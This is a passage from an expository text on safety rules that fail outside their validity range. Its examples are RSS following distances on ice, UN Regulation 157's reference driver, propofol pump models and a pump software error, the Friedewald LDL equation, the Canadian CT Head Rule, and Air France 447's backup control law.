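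Any series of sensor readings has some chance of being badly wrong, and a car that must react within half a second cannot collect enough readings to make that chance negligible. The sensors may also fail to detect the other vehicle, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS then cannot guarantee that the car will not hit it.

### Safe gaps and usable roads

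An engineer could respond by choosing the worst value for every parameter, but the cars would then need more road space. The table shows the worked example for a lane full of five-metre cars, all keeping the minimum gap.

| Guaranteed rear braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 2,570 |
| 4 | 58 | 1,420 |
| 2 | 143 | 610 |
| 1 | 312 | 280 |

Koopman and colleagues calculated that a car on ice needs a following distance of more than half a kilometre if the car ahead is on a good surface and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. Other drivers would not tolerate such a gap on a warm summer day, and some would presumably move into it, making it too short again.

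Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated the conflict. They wanted a rule to be both sound, meaning that its assumptions hold, and useful, meaning that traffic still flows. Assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly would be very sound, but it would mean treating every moving car as a stationary obstacle. They wanted regulators to set reasonable values for the parameters and wrote that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, but separate values help only if the car knows which surface it is on.

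Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua later explained what they meant by "reasonable" in *Vision Zero* (2019). They say a careful driver prepares for events that are unexpected but reasonable and completely ignores unreasonable ones. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, compares this with assuming that no comet will strike the road. If one does, nobody blames the car. This is a defensible standard of blame, but it is less helpful to an engineer choosing a fallback, because ice that nobody could have expected still lengthens the stopping distance.

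*Vision Zero* also lists brake failures and undetected vehicles as exceptions to the guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that such failures would occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, and infer that RSS would eliminate at least 99% of accidents if every vehicle used it. They assumed the 1% figure rather than measuring it. The figure is also an average over all dangerous situations, but on an icy morning the braking assumption could fail for most of the cars on a road at once.

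The braking that RSS requires can be harsh, so *Vision Zero* extends the proof to any pattern of braking, including one that builds up gradually. A car that brakes gradually starts to slow down earlier, which is more comfortable and gives the driver behind more warning. The pattern must still end at a guaranteed rate of braking. *Vision Zero* suggests getting information about the road from a map that other cars keep up to date.

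Some later researchers have tried to choose better constants. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes a method that derives them from recordings of motorway traffic. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values that match average driving may be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones. It proposes using a vision-language model, a learned system that interprets images and text, to adapt the limits to the car's surroundings. Such a system might recognise snow and adjust the limits, but the safety rule would then depend on a learned component. If that component mistook ice for wet asphalt, the following distance would be proven safe only for wet asphalt.

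Koopman and colleagues preferred to keep the uncertainty outside the proof. They would divide a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or steep road with possible ice, and calculate the worst-case gap within each. A separate part of the software would choose which region applied, partly from prior evidence. If temperatures fell below freezing after rain, for example, it would choose the region for scattered ice even if no sensor had detected any. Bridges freeze before other roads, so in cold weather a car could increase its gap before reaching one. The car might also test its brakes lightly from time to time.

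This would give short gaps on good roads and long ones where caution is needed. But the car would have to pick the right region, which is hard because friction varies in patches and existing sensors measure it poorly, as *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) explains. The car also can't predict a lorry's spilled cargo from weather or maps. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between regions to future work, so their proposal states which conditions must hold for the proof to apply, but not how likely they are to hold.

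### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have published numbers of the kind that RSS calls for, although for a different purpose. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An approved system may not cause any crash that is foreseeable and preventable. An annex describes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver for deciding which crashes are preventable. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated system should too.

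The annex offers the models as guidance and applies them to three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. In the first model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774g within 0.6 seconds. The annex states that a driver following two seconds behind can avoid a crash even if the car ahead brakes at 1g. At 60 kilometres per hour, a two-second gap is 33 metres, and the model's figures imply that the driver needs about 28. If the road let the following driver brake at only 2 metres per second squared while the car ahead still braked at 1g, the driver would need about 79 metres.

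The second model is closer to RSS. Its formula is almost the same but leaves out acceleration during the reaction time. It assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared, and maximum braking of 6 for the car itself and 7 for the car ahead. RSS has a single threshold, but this model responds gradually. With both cars at 25 metres per second, the following car starts to brake gently when the gap falls below about 56 metres, and its braking reaches 4 metres per second squared at about 28 metres. If it is closing dangerously, a second calculation can raise the braking to 6.

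Both sets of parameters specify a road friction of 1.0, which means a good dry surface. The annex lists friction, curves and lighting as factors that an assessor could add, but gives no values for rain, snow or ice. The binding part of the text has no such values either, so an approved passenger car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour must keep at least 26.7 metres behind the car ahead, whatever the surface. At that speed, RSS with the values of the worked example gives 30 metres, or 69 metres if the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared.

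For cars that cut in, the regulation sets a limit based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid a crash if this time is longer than

closing speed/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

provided that the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared and the 0.35 a reaction time. In the cut-in that made the Intelligent Driver Model brake at more than four times the acceleration of gravity, the closing speed was 5 metres per second and the gap 10 metres. The time to collision was therefore 2 seconds, well above the limit of 0.77, and an approved system would have to cope. With braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 1.6 seconds, so it could not avoid some of the crashes that the formula treats as avoidable.

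The United Nations regulation sets only qualitative requirements for slippery roads. The system must adapt its speed to bad weather, which is also listed as an event that may require the system to return control to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself on the same slippery road that prompted the request.

This version has been in force since January 2023. The four supplements that followed up to June 2025 deal with other matters, such as data recording and electromagnetic interference, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). In June 2026 the UN adopted a broader regulation for automated driving, which requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Under a British proposal for the regulation's guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would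 be asked to explain how they determine that level, and could use a reference driver as one of several accepted methods.

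## Clinical formulas applied to patients they do not fit

Medicine relies on many hand-written formulas, including those that can back up learned insulin controllers. Researchers fit each formula to measurements from a particular group of people, and doctors then apply it to patients who may be heavier, older or taking other drugs. Some of these formulas fail even though the relevant number is among their inputs, so a computer could detect the problem with a single comparison. By contrast, the formula for a safe following distance fails on ice because none of its inputs describes the road.

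### How a propofol pump calculates a dose

Propofol is an anaesthetic given through a vein. The anaesthetist can set the infusion rate by hand or use target-controlled infusion, in which a pump calculates the rate. For this, the anaesthetist enters the patient's age, sex, height and weight and chooses a target concentration, often 4 to 6 micrograms per millilitre to put a healthy adult to sleep quickly. The pump uses a pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how a drug spreads through the body and leaves it.

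The usual model has three compartments. The drug enters a central compartment, which includes the blood. From there it moves to and from two others, which represent tissues that fill quickly and tissues that fill slowly. It leaves the body only from the central compartment. The pump starts with a large dose to bring the central concentration up to the target, then adds enough to replace what passes into the tissues and what the body breaks down. As the tissues fill, the infusion rate settles towards

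rate = target concentration × clearance,

where clearance is the volume of plasma that the body in effect frees of the drug each minute. Because the brain lags behind the blood, many pumps can aim at the concentration in the brain instead. They briefly raise the blood concentration above the target so that the brain reaches it sooner.

The pump repeats this calculation every ten seconds, according to *Alaris PK Syringe Pump Propofol-Schnider Model*, a supplement to the pump's manual from its maker, BD. The pump does not measure propofol in the patient's blood, so it can only compare the target with the concentration that its model predicts. BD gives an accuracy of ±5%, but that figure describes only how closely the pump follows the model. The model's error in predicting the patient's concentration is larger. *Guidelines for the safe practice of total intravenous anaesthesia (TIVA)*, guidance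 for Britain and Ireland by Nimmo, Absalom and colleagues, puts the average difference between predicted and measured concentrations at usually less than 25%. It may be considerably greater in patients unlike those in the original study.

Anaesthetists can work with errors of this size because they watch the patient and adjust the target. If the pump consistently delivers 20% too much, the anaesthetist lowers the target until the patient's response is right. The initial dose is harder to correct because the pump delivers most of it before there is a response to observe. Models give different initial doses even for ordinary patients. *Pharmacokinetic models for propofol* (Absalom, Mani and colleagues, 2009) compared the two most common models, Marsh and Schnider, for a 70 kg patient and a target of 4 micrograms per millilitre in the brain. The Schnider model gave an initial dose of 77 mg.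 The Marsh model gave 172 mg, or 98 mg with a later estimate of how fast the drug reaches the brain.

The calculation also depends on how much propofol is already in the patient. If someone switches the pump off during an operation, the model resets its estimate of that amount to zero. BD warns that restarting the pump in the same mode could then give an overdose.

### Lean mass that falls as weight rises

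The Schnider model comes from a study of 24 volunteers who weighed between 44 and 123 kg. Its equation for clearance, as given by Struys, in *Dosing Anesthetics and analgesics in the Obese patient*, is

Cl = 1.89 + 0.0456(W − 77) − 0.0681(L − 59) + 0.0264(H − 177).

Here Cl is clearance in litres per minute, W is total weight in kilograms, H is height in centimetres and L is lean body mass, roughly the weight of everything except fat. Clearance increases with total weight and decreases with lean mass. In most patients the two rise together, so the lean mass term limits the effect of the weight term.

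The pump has no way of measuring lean mass and estimates it with the James equation, published in 1976:

men: L = 1.10W − 128(W/H)²

women: L = 1.07W − 148(W/H)².

The first term is proportional to weight and the second to its square, so at high enough weights the second grows faster than the first. For a man of fixed height, L peaks when 1.10 = 256W/H². Because H is in centimetres, W/H² is the body mass index (BMI, in kg/m²) divided by 10,000. The peak is therefore at a BMI of 11,000/256, or about 43, for men and 10,700/296, or about 36, for women. Absalom and colleagues put the two peaks at about 42 and 37. Above these values, the equation gives a heavier patient of the same height a smaller lean mass.

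For a man 175 cm tall, the equation's estimate of lean mass peaks at 72.4 kg, when he weighs 132 kg. At 180 kg, the estimate is 62.6 kg, the same as for a man of his height who weighs 83 kg. At 263 kg, the estimate falls to zero.

With a lean mass of 62.5 kg, the 83 kg man has a calculated clearance of

1.89 + 0.0456 × 6 − 0.0681 × 3.5 + 0.0264 × (−2) ≈ 1.87 litres per minute.

For the man who weighs 180 kg, the weight term becomes 0.0456 × 103 while the other terms hardly change, and the clearance is 6.29 litres per minute. At a target of 4 micrograms per millilitre (4 mg per litre), the infusion settles towards 450 mg an hour for the first man and 1,510 mg an hour for the second. The second man receives 3.4 times as much propofol, although he weighs about 2.2 times as much.

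The infusion rate does not show the point at which calculated lean mass starts to fall as weight increases. Absalom and colleagues describe the rate beyond that point as increasing exponentially, but substituting the James equation into the clearance equation gives a quadratic in weight that rises smoothly from a BMI of about 17, with no kink at 43. An anaesthetist comparing the rates for two heavy patients would see only that the heavier one receives more, as expected.

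### Remedies inside the pump

Absalom and colleagues compared the two pumps then on sale that let hospitals use any brand of propofol. The two makers had dealt with the fault differently. The Asena PK, the pump line that BD's supplement belongs to, accepted the patient's real weight but held lean mass at its maximum for that height. The Base Primea refused any weight above the point where lean mass peaks, so the anaesthetist had to enter a lower one.

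Researchers have proposed other remedies. One is a better equation for lean mass. For men, Struys lists

L = 9,270W/(6,680 + 216 × BMI),

which never turns downwards. At 175 cm and 107 kg, a BMI of 35, it agrees with the James equation on a lean mass of about 70 kg. At 180 kg it gives 86 kg instead of 63. Another remedy is to enter an adjusted weight, made up of the patient's ideal weight for their height plus 40% of the excess. For the man in the example, that is 70 + 0.4 × 110 = 114 kg. A third is to replace the model. The Eleveld model, which its developers fitted to data from 1,033 people, does without lean mass in its clearance equation. For a man receiving no opioids, its clearance is 1.79 × (W/70)^0.75, so doubling the weight raises clearance by about 68%.

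The table applies each of these to the same man, who is 175 cm tall and weighs 180 kg, with a target of 4 micrograms per millilitre.

| Method | Weight used (kg) | Lean mass (kg) | Clearance (litres/min) | Eventual rate (mg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James equation as published | 180 | 62.6 | 6.29 | 1,510 |
| Lean mass held at its maximum | 180 | 72.4 | 5.62 | 1,350 |
| Newer lean mass equation | 180 | 86.1 | 4.69 | 1,120 |
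| Eleveld model | 180 | not used | 3.63 | 870 |
| Weight limited to the James peak | 132 | 72.4 | 3.42 | 820 |
| Adjusted weight | 114 | 71.1 | 2.70 | 650 |

Holding lean mass at its maximum removes the paradox but lowers the dose by only about a tenth. Most of the increase comes from the weight term, and the volunteer study had no data above 123 kg to check it. Absalom and colleagues thought this remedy reasonable, because very obese patients do need more propofol to stay asleep, but they wanted studies to confirm it. Although the two pumps' remedies address the same fault, one pump would eventually infuse about 65% more propofol than the other.

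*Allometric or Lean Body Mass Scaling of Propofol Pharmacokinetics* (2012) goes further than Absalom and colleagues did, concluding that the Schnider model as programmed into pumps cannot be used above a BMI of 40 because it gives too much propofol. In simulations with better lean mass equations, the model delivered amounts similar to those of models that, like Eleveld's, scale clearance with a power of weight. In the table, the Schnider and Eleveld models still differ by about 30% at 180 kg, but by only 12% at 138 kg, a BMI of 45.

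### What blood samples showed

These calculations show how far the methods disagree, but only measurements can show which is right. *Performance of propofol target-controlled infusion models in the obese* (2014) compares the predictions of five models with propofol concentrations measured in 294 arterial blood samples from 20 patients having weight-loss surgery, whose BMIs ranged from 35 to 52.

All five models tended to predict too little propofol in the blood when given the patients' real weight, so a pump using one of them overshoots its target. With real weight, an early version of the Eleveld model did best. Measured concentrations were typically 18% above its predictions, and its typical error in either direction was 27.5%. Using adjusted weight instead markedly improved the old models. Schnider and Marsh then had a typical bias below 10% and a typical error below 25%, better than any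 model using real weight.

That result favours a crude correction over a more elaborate model, at least in a small group whose heaviest member weighed 141 kg. But the correction may not stay accurate throughout an operation. Absalom and colleagues describe an earlier trial that used adjusted weight with the Marsh model in obese patients. Predictions were good for the first 20 minutes, but after 40 minutes measured concentrations were significantly lower than predicted. There is a physiological reason to expect this, because the dose that puts a patient to sleep depends mostly on lean mass, whereas the rate that keeps the patient asleep depends more on total weight. Entering one substitute weight cannot correct both in a model that scales everything in proportion to weight.

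The Eleveld model was designed to avoid such corrections. Its data came from premature babies, people in their late eighties and patients weighing up to 160 kg, so even this model must extrapolate for a man of 180 kg. *Prospective clinical validation of the Eleveld propofol pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model in general anaesthesia* (2021) reports a test of the later version on new patients. According to Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues (2026), in *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model*, the test included 25 children, 25 adults, 25 older people and 25 obese adults. The typical error was below 30% in every group. The average bias was within the customary 20% limit for the obese patients but reached −27% for the older ones, which by the usual convention means their blood contained less propofol than the model predicted.

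A model with a wider envelope may therefore still perform worse than the old one for some patients the old one covered. Chatzistavridis and colleagues cite a 2025 systematic review in which the Schnider model remained less biased than Eleveld's in older patients, although Eleveld's generally predicted best. A hospital that changes models to suit its obese patients may lose accuracy in its elderly ones. Fresenius Kabi's *IV anaesthesia solutions tailored to optimise your workflow*, a brochure for pumps with the Eleveld model, presents it as one model suitable for all patients. That fairly describes the range of people in the data, but the model's error varies across that range.

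Braathen, Rigby-Jones and colleagues (2024) presented a newer model and added data on very obese patients in *Pharmacokinetics of propofol in severely obese surgical patients*. They took samples from 69 people with BMIs up to 67, including 21 above 50, and reported a bias of 1.4% and a typical error of about 22%. These figures come from an evaluation done after the model was built, which was a less demanding test than the 2021 test of Eleveld's model.

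Other drugs, as well as body size, can take a patient outside the model. The Eleveld model has a yes-or-no input for other anaesthetic drugs, which pumps commonly label as opioid use. Some anaesthetists now avoid opioids and combine propofol with drugs that were largely absent from the model's data, such as the sedative dexmedetomidine. Chatzistavridis and colleagues describe a trial in which dexmedetomidine reduced the propofol that patients needed by about 30%. Neither input value represents this effect. The propofol concentration in the blood could match the prediction and still be too high for that patient, so the anaesthetist has to choose a lower target.

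### A correction left on in the wrong model

In 2024 the Swiss eye hospital where the anaesthetist Nicolas Milliet works adopted B. Braun's Space+ pumps, which run the Eleveld model. Milliet's 2025 paper *Identification of an error in the implementation of the Eleveld model* describes a 63-year-old man, 173 cm tall and weighing 100 kg, for whom the pump calculated an initial dose of 162 mg. This seemed low, and simulation software using the same model and inputs gave 192 mg.

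Milliet and two colleagues then compared the pump with the simulation for an imaginary man of increasing weight. The doses were similar up to a BMI of 30, where the pump's dose dropped abruptly. They suspected that the pump was replacing the real weight of obese patients with an adjusted one, and the manufacturer confirmed it after consulting Douglas Eleveld, who developed the model. Older models need that correction, but Eleveld's already allows for obesity, so the pump was correcting twice. The shortfall grew with the patient's weight. (Even the correction has more than one form. Milliet subtracts 40% of the excess weight from the total, while Absalom and colleagues add 40% of it to the ideal weight, which gives a lower figure.)

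With the Schnider model, a sound arithmetic rule was applied beyond its range and gave too much propofol. In this case, a safeguard against that kind of error gave too little, to patients the model was built to handle. Too much propofol can cause low blood pressure and a slow recovery, while too little risks a patient being aware during surgery. The manufacturer planned a software update, and *Propofol pump software error*, an alert from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA), warned that the college's members might be underdosing patients without knowing it.

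Milliet knew the model well and noticed the error because 162 mg looked wrong. The abrupt drop would have been obvious on a graph of dose against weight, but an anaesthetist sees the dose for only one patient at a time.

### The Friedewald equation

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol in the blood, and doctors use the amount of it to decide who needs treatment to prevent heart disease. The reference method separates the blood's lipoproteins, the particles that carry its fats, in an ultracentrifuge, which is slow and laborious. In 1972 Friedewald and two colleagues published an equation that needs only routine tests:

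LDL cholesterol = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides/5,

with all quantities in milligrams per decilitre. HDL is high-density lipoprotein. Wolska, Mansourian and colleagues (2026), in *New Methods for Calculating LDL-Cholesterol and Related Biomarkers of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, explain its reasoning. In a fasting patient, nearly all the cholesterol travels in LDL, HDL or a third carrier, very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL). Subtracting the cholesterol in the other two leaves the LDL. Routine tests do not measure VLDL cholesterol, but VLDL contains about five times as much triglyceride as cholesterol, so the equation divides triglycerides by five.

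The Friedewald equation assumes a five-to-one ratio of triglycerides to VLDL cholesterol, which does not hold when triglycerides are high. VLDL particles are then larger and hold more triglyceride for each unit of cholesterol, so the equation subtracts too much. Friedewald and colleagues knew this, and laboratories generally do not report a calculated value when triglycerides exceed 400 mg/dL.

Errors become substantial well before that limit. *The Validation of a Novel, Sex-Specific LDL-Cholesterol Equation* compares several equations with direct measurement in 23,757 Korean adults. The table gives the median absolute error, so half the people in each group had a larger error.

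| Triglycerides (mg/dL) | People | Friedewald | Sampson-NIH | Extended Martin–Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 13,945 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 200 to 400 | 8,543 | 9.7% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| 400 to 800 | 1,269 | 27.4% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Friedewald's median error almost doubles between the first group and the second, although both are inside the limit. The direction of the error can also change. *LDL-cholesterol measurement in diabetic type 2 patients* cites a Brazilian study of more than 10,000 people in which the equation overestimated LDL cholesterol at triglycerides below 150, was about right from 150 to 300, and underestimated it from 300 to 400. Gupta, Pakhare and colleagues (2026), in *Underestimation of Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol (LDL-C) Using the Friedewald Equation*, also report underestimates at high triglycerides.

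Direct measurement is an imperfect standard, however. Wolska and colleagues point out that routine automated tests sometimes differ substantially from the ultracentrifuge method, especially in patients with abnormal blood fats. Part of the error in such comparisons may therefore come from the test.

The triglyceride limit of 400 also does not exclude patients with low LDL, for whom the same error is proportionally larger. Suppose a patient has total cholesterol of 150, HDL cholesterol of 40 and triglycerides of 350. The equation gives an LDL of 150 − 40 − 70 = 40. If this patient's true ratio of triglycerides to VLDL cholesterol is seven to one, VLDL cholesterol is 50 rather than 70 and LDL is 60. In another patient with total cholesterol of 250 and the same other values, the equation gives 140 instead of 160. The error is 20 in both cases, but it is a third of the first patient's LDL and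 an eighth of the second's. The error could also change the first patient's treatment, because American guidance for people at very high risk suggests considering additional drugs when LDL remains at 55 or above.

The Friedewald equation's inaccuracy at low LDL mattered less when few people had such low levels. Newer drugs combined with statins have brought some patients below 10 mg/dL. More patients are now in the range where the equation is least accurate, but the equation and its triglyceride limit have not changed. Wolska and colleagues found that up to a third of people with a Friedewald value under 70 mg/dL have a falsely low result, by as much as 30 mg/dL.

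It is not always possible to tell from the inputs that the equation does not fit a patient. In familial dysbetalipoproteinaemia, an inherited disorder, VLDL contains unusually large amounts of cholesterol, so the equation subtracts too little and overestimates LDL. A patient with the disorder can have the same inputs as a patient without it but a lower LDL, so a limit on triglycerides would not separate them.

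Later equations let the ratio vary. The Martin–Hopkins method takes the divisor from a 180-cell table, according to the patient's triglycerides and non-HDL cholesterol. The Sampson-NIH equation replaces the fixed ratio with a curve. The triglyceride limit is 800 for both an extended version of Martin–Hopkins and the original Sampson-NIH equation, and 1,000 for a 2025 revision of Sampson-NIH. Wolska and colleagues, who work at the US National Institutes of Health, where the Sampson-NIH equations originated, rate the revision best for low LDL. In the Korean comparison, Martin–Hopkins was slightly better than the original Sampson-NIH equation overall but slightly worse for people with LDL under 70. The sex-specific equation being tested beat both. In each of these rankings, the equation that the researchers had set out to promote or test came first, but Friedewald came last in all of them.

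### The Canadian CT Head Rule

Unlike lean mass and LDL equations, which return a number for anyone whose measurements are entered, a decision rule can specify which patients it applies to. Stiell and colleagues published the Canadian CT Head Rule in 2001 to help emergency doctors decide which adults with a minor head injury need a brain scan. It covers people who briefly lost consciousness, lost some memory or were disoriented, and who are now awake and at most mildly confused. The rule recommends a scan for patients with any of seven features, such as repeated vomiting, signs of a skull fracture or being 65 or older.

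Stiell and colleagues derived the rule from 3,121 patients in ten Canadian hospitals. The five high-risk features identified all 44 patients who needed neurosurgery or similar treatment, but with so few cases, the true proportion could be as low as 92%. All seven features together identified 98.4% of the clinically important brain injuries.

The study excluded several groups, including children under 16, pregnant women, people who had had a seizure after the injury, and people with a bleeding disorder or taking anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. A doctor can still answer all seven questions about a patient on the anticoagulant warfarin, and the answers may all be reassuring. But none of the questions covers medication, and a blow that does most people no lasting harm can cause a dangerous bleed in that patient.

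The British AHEAD study (Mason and colleagues, 2017) followed about 3,500 people on warfarin who came to hospital after a head injury. About 6% had a serious outcome, such as death, surgery or a significant injury on a scan. Among those who were fully alert and had no symptoms, the figure was still about 2.7%. The study does not measure how many injuries the rule would miss, because many of these patients had never lost consciousness or memory and so would have been outside the rule even without warfarin. Their median age was 79, and the rule recommends a scan for anyone it covers who is 65 or over. A doctor who wrongly applied it to patients on warfarin would therefore still scan most of the older ones. The exclusion matters most for patients under 65, whose age does not trigger a scan.

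### Limits on paper and limits in the device

A pump can reject a patient whom a published study excluded, even if the doctor does not remember the exclusion. Nimmo and colleagues state that pumps with the Schnider model accept only a BMI below 35 for women and below 42 for men, just short of the points where the James equation's estimate of lean mass starts to fall as weight rises. Absalom and colleagues, however, describe the Asena PK as accepting heavier patients and holding their lean mass constant. The "Model Restrictions" section of BD's supplement mentions no BMI limit, so it does not settle whether BD's own pump has one.

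The enforced limit is set at the point where the arithmetic fails, which lies outside the validity envelope supported by the evidence. A man 196 cm tall who weighs 160 kg has a BMI just under 42, so a pump with that limit would accept him, although the heaviest volunteer in the Schnider study weighed 123 kg. The 2014 blood samples showed that the model underestimated concentrations in a group whose BMIs started at 35.

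A patient whom the pump refuses still needs an anaesthetic. For people above the BMI limit, NHS Scotland's *TIVA guide* suggests considering the highest weight that the pump allows for their height. The 180 kg man would then be entered as about 128 kg, and the infusion would settle near 780 mg an hour, roughly 10% below the Eleveld figure. That may well be a sensible dose, but the pump accepts the entry only because the weight is false, and the concentration it displays is calculated for a lighter man. The guide also suggests subtracting 20% from an obese patient's weight. For this man that gives 144 kg, which is under the Marsh pump's limit of 150 kg but which a Schnider pump would still refuse.

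Even so, an anaesthetist who enters a false weight knows it is false and can treat the display with caution. B. Braun's pump made a similar substitution without telling the user. A fallback that visibly refuses is safer than one that silently corrects only if someone has time to respond and has another method ready.

Anaesthetists often have a fallback that does not rely on the pump's model. If a pump fails, the Scottish guide's preferred option is to change to an inhaled anaesthetic, unless the patient cannot have one. Anaesthetists can monitor the concentration of an inhaled drug continuously in the patient's breath, and Struys notes that this concentration needs no correction for weight. The method therefore does not depend on the James equation or on any estimate of clearance, so obesity that puts a patient outside the pump's model does not invalidate it in the same way.

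## Air France 447 and the backup control law

Like an anaesthetist whose pump has failed, airline pilots who lose their speed readings have a method that does not need them: they set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which together keep the aircraft at a safe speed. The crew of Air France flight 447 never used it. On 1 June 2009, ice probably blocked the speed probes of their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the flight computers changed to a backup control law with fewer safeguards. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from recorders that searchers raised from the seabed almost two years afterwards. (BEA is France's authority for investigating civil air accidents.)

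### Normal law and alternate law

A330 pilots fly with a small sidestick, which sends electrical signals to the flight computers. The control law turns these signals into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a vertical acceleration, and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the aircraft roughly holds its height.

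Normal law also limits the pitch and bank angles, acceleration, speed and angle of attack that a pilot can command. The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls, or loses lift. Normal law keeps the angle below that point, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

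Alternate law is the fallback, and it has several versions. Flight 447 entered alternate 2B, which applies when the computers have rejected all three speed sources. Pulling the stick still commands an acceleration, and the limit on acceleration remains, but moving the stick sideways now controls the wing surfaces directly. The aircraft loses its protections against flying too fast, too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, and a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack protection. The computers also stop calculating the limit speeds they normally display.

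Normal law adjusts its response to the stick according to speed. Alternate 2B has no reliable speed data, so it fixes some coefficients at values suited to 330 knots (about 610 kilometres per hour), the highest speed allowed with the flaps retracted. Speed, an input to normal law, thus becomes an unstated assumption of alternate 2B. According to the BEA, this hardly changes how the aircraft handles, although the response can be unusual at abnormally low speeds.

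A second weakness is that the stick gives the pilot no warning of an approaching stall. In a conventional aircraft that is slowing down, the pilot has to pull back further and further to hold height, but the A330 needs no such pull. Regulators had accepted this because the protections prevented a stall anyway, but alternate 2B removes the protections without restoring the need to pull. If thrust is too low for level flight, the aircraft will slow down and eventually stall without anyone touching the stick.

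### Why iced probes trigger the change

A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Sensors elsewhere measure the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. At low speeds the relation is approximately

v = √(2(p_t − p_s)/ρ),

where p_t is the pressure in the tube, p_s the still-air pressure and ρ the density of the air. (A fast jet needs a correction because the air compresses.) If ice crystals block the tube, p_t can fall towards p_s, and the calculated speed collapses while the aircraft flies on as before. BEA gives the example of an A330 at Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound, whose measured Mach number drops to 0.3. The displayed airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97. The computers also turn a real headwind of 30 knots into a tailwind of 249, the kind of contradiction that a check against a model could catch.

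The A330's flight computers normally use the middle value from its three speed systems. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. This voting works when one probe fails at a time, but three probes in the same cloud can ice up together and give the same wrong value. The computers therefore also change to alternate law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second. On flight 447, they detected a sudden fall in several speeds almost at once and correctly stopped using the wrong readings.

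### From autopilot disconnection to impact

The captain had left to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet in light turbulence. It began to roll to the right, and the pilot flying corrected with large sideways movements of the stick while pulling it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. The other pilot called out the loss of speed readings and the change to alternate law, and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

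BEA simulated the same minute with nobody touching the stick. The aircraft gradually rolled, but its nose angle and height changed little. So the fallback law would have held the aircraft roughly level at first, and the climb came mainly from the pilot's commands. The simulation ends at 2:10:54 because after that the aircraft left the conditions in which flight tests had validated the aerodynamic model.

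The stall warning began sounding continuously at 2:10:51, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back. At the top of the climb, near 38,000 feet, the angle of attack was 16 degrees. The aircraft then fell, and when the captain returned at 2:11:42 it was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. The angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon and its engines working normally.

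The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. All three agreed again at about the time the climb ended, but the computers stayed in alternate 2B, with its reduced protections, until the impact. Some Simplex systems instead switch back once conditions are normal.

The A330 also has an abnormal-attitude law, which stops the automatic trimming of the tailplane in conditions such as a bank of more than 125 degrees. On flight 447, the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up within about a minute of the stall warning, and it stayed there. The computers' rejection of the air data had triggered one fallback law, but it also meant that only the aircraft's motion sensors could trigger the abnormal-attitude law, and their readings never met its conditions.

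### When the stall warning fell silent

The stall warning compares the highest valid angle of attack with a threshold. This threshold is constant below about Mach 0.3, decreases above that speed, and decreases faster from about Mach 0.75. At cruising speed, it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack. The warning therefore depends on measurements of both angle of attack and speed, and on flight 447 both caused it to give wrong indications.

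| Time (UTC) | Readings | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Angle briefly above the threshold for cruising speed | Two bursts, each under a second |
| 2:10:13 to 2:10:19 | False low speeds probably raise the threshold to about 10° | Silent, although it should have sounded for about four of these seconds |
| 2:10:51 to 2:11:45 | Angle rises from about 6° to about 40° | Continuous for 54 seconds |
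| 2:11:45 to 2:14:28 | Measured speeds fall below 60 knots and recover repeatedly | Restarts ten times |

In the first seconds, the iced probes made the aircraft appear slow. A slow aircraft can fly at a higher angle of attack, so the threshold rose well above the measured angle and the warning stopped. The crew heard two fragments instead of longer warnings, and may have taken them for false alarms.

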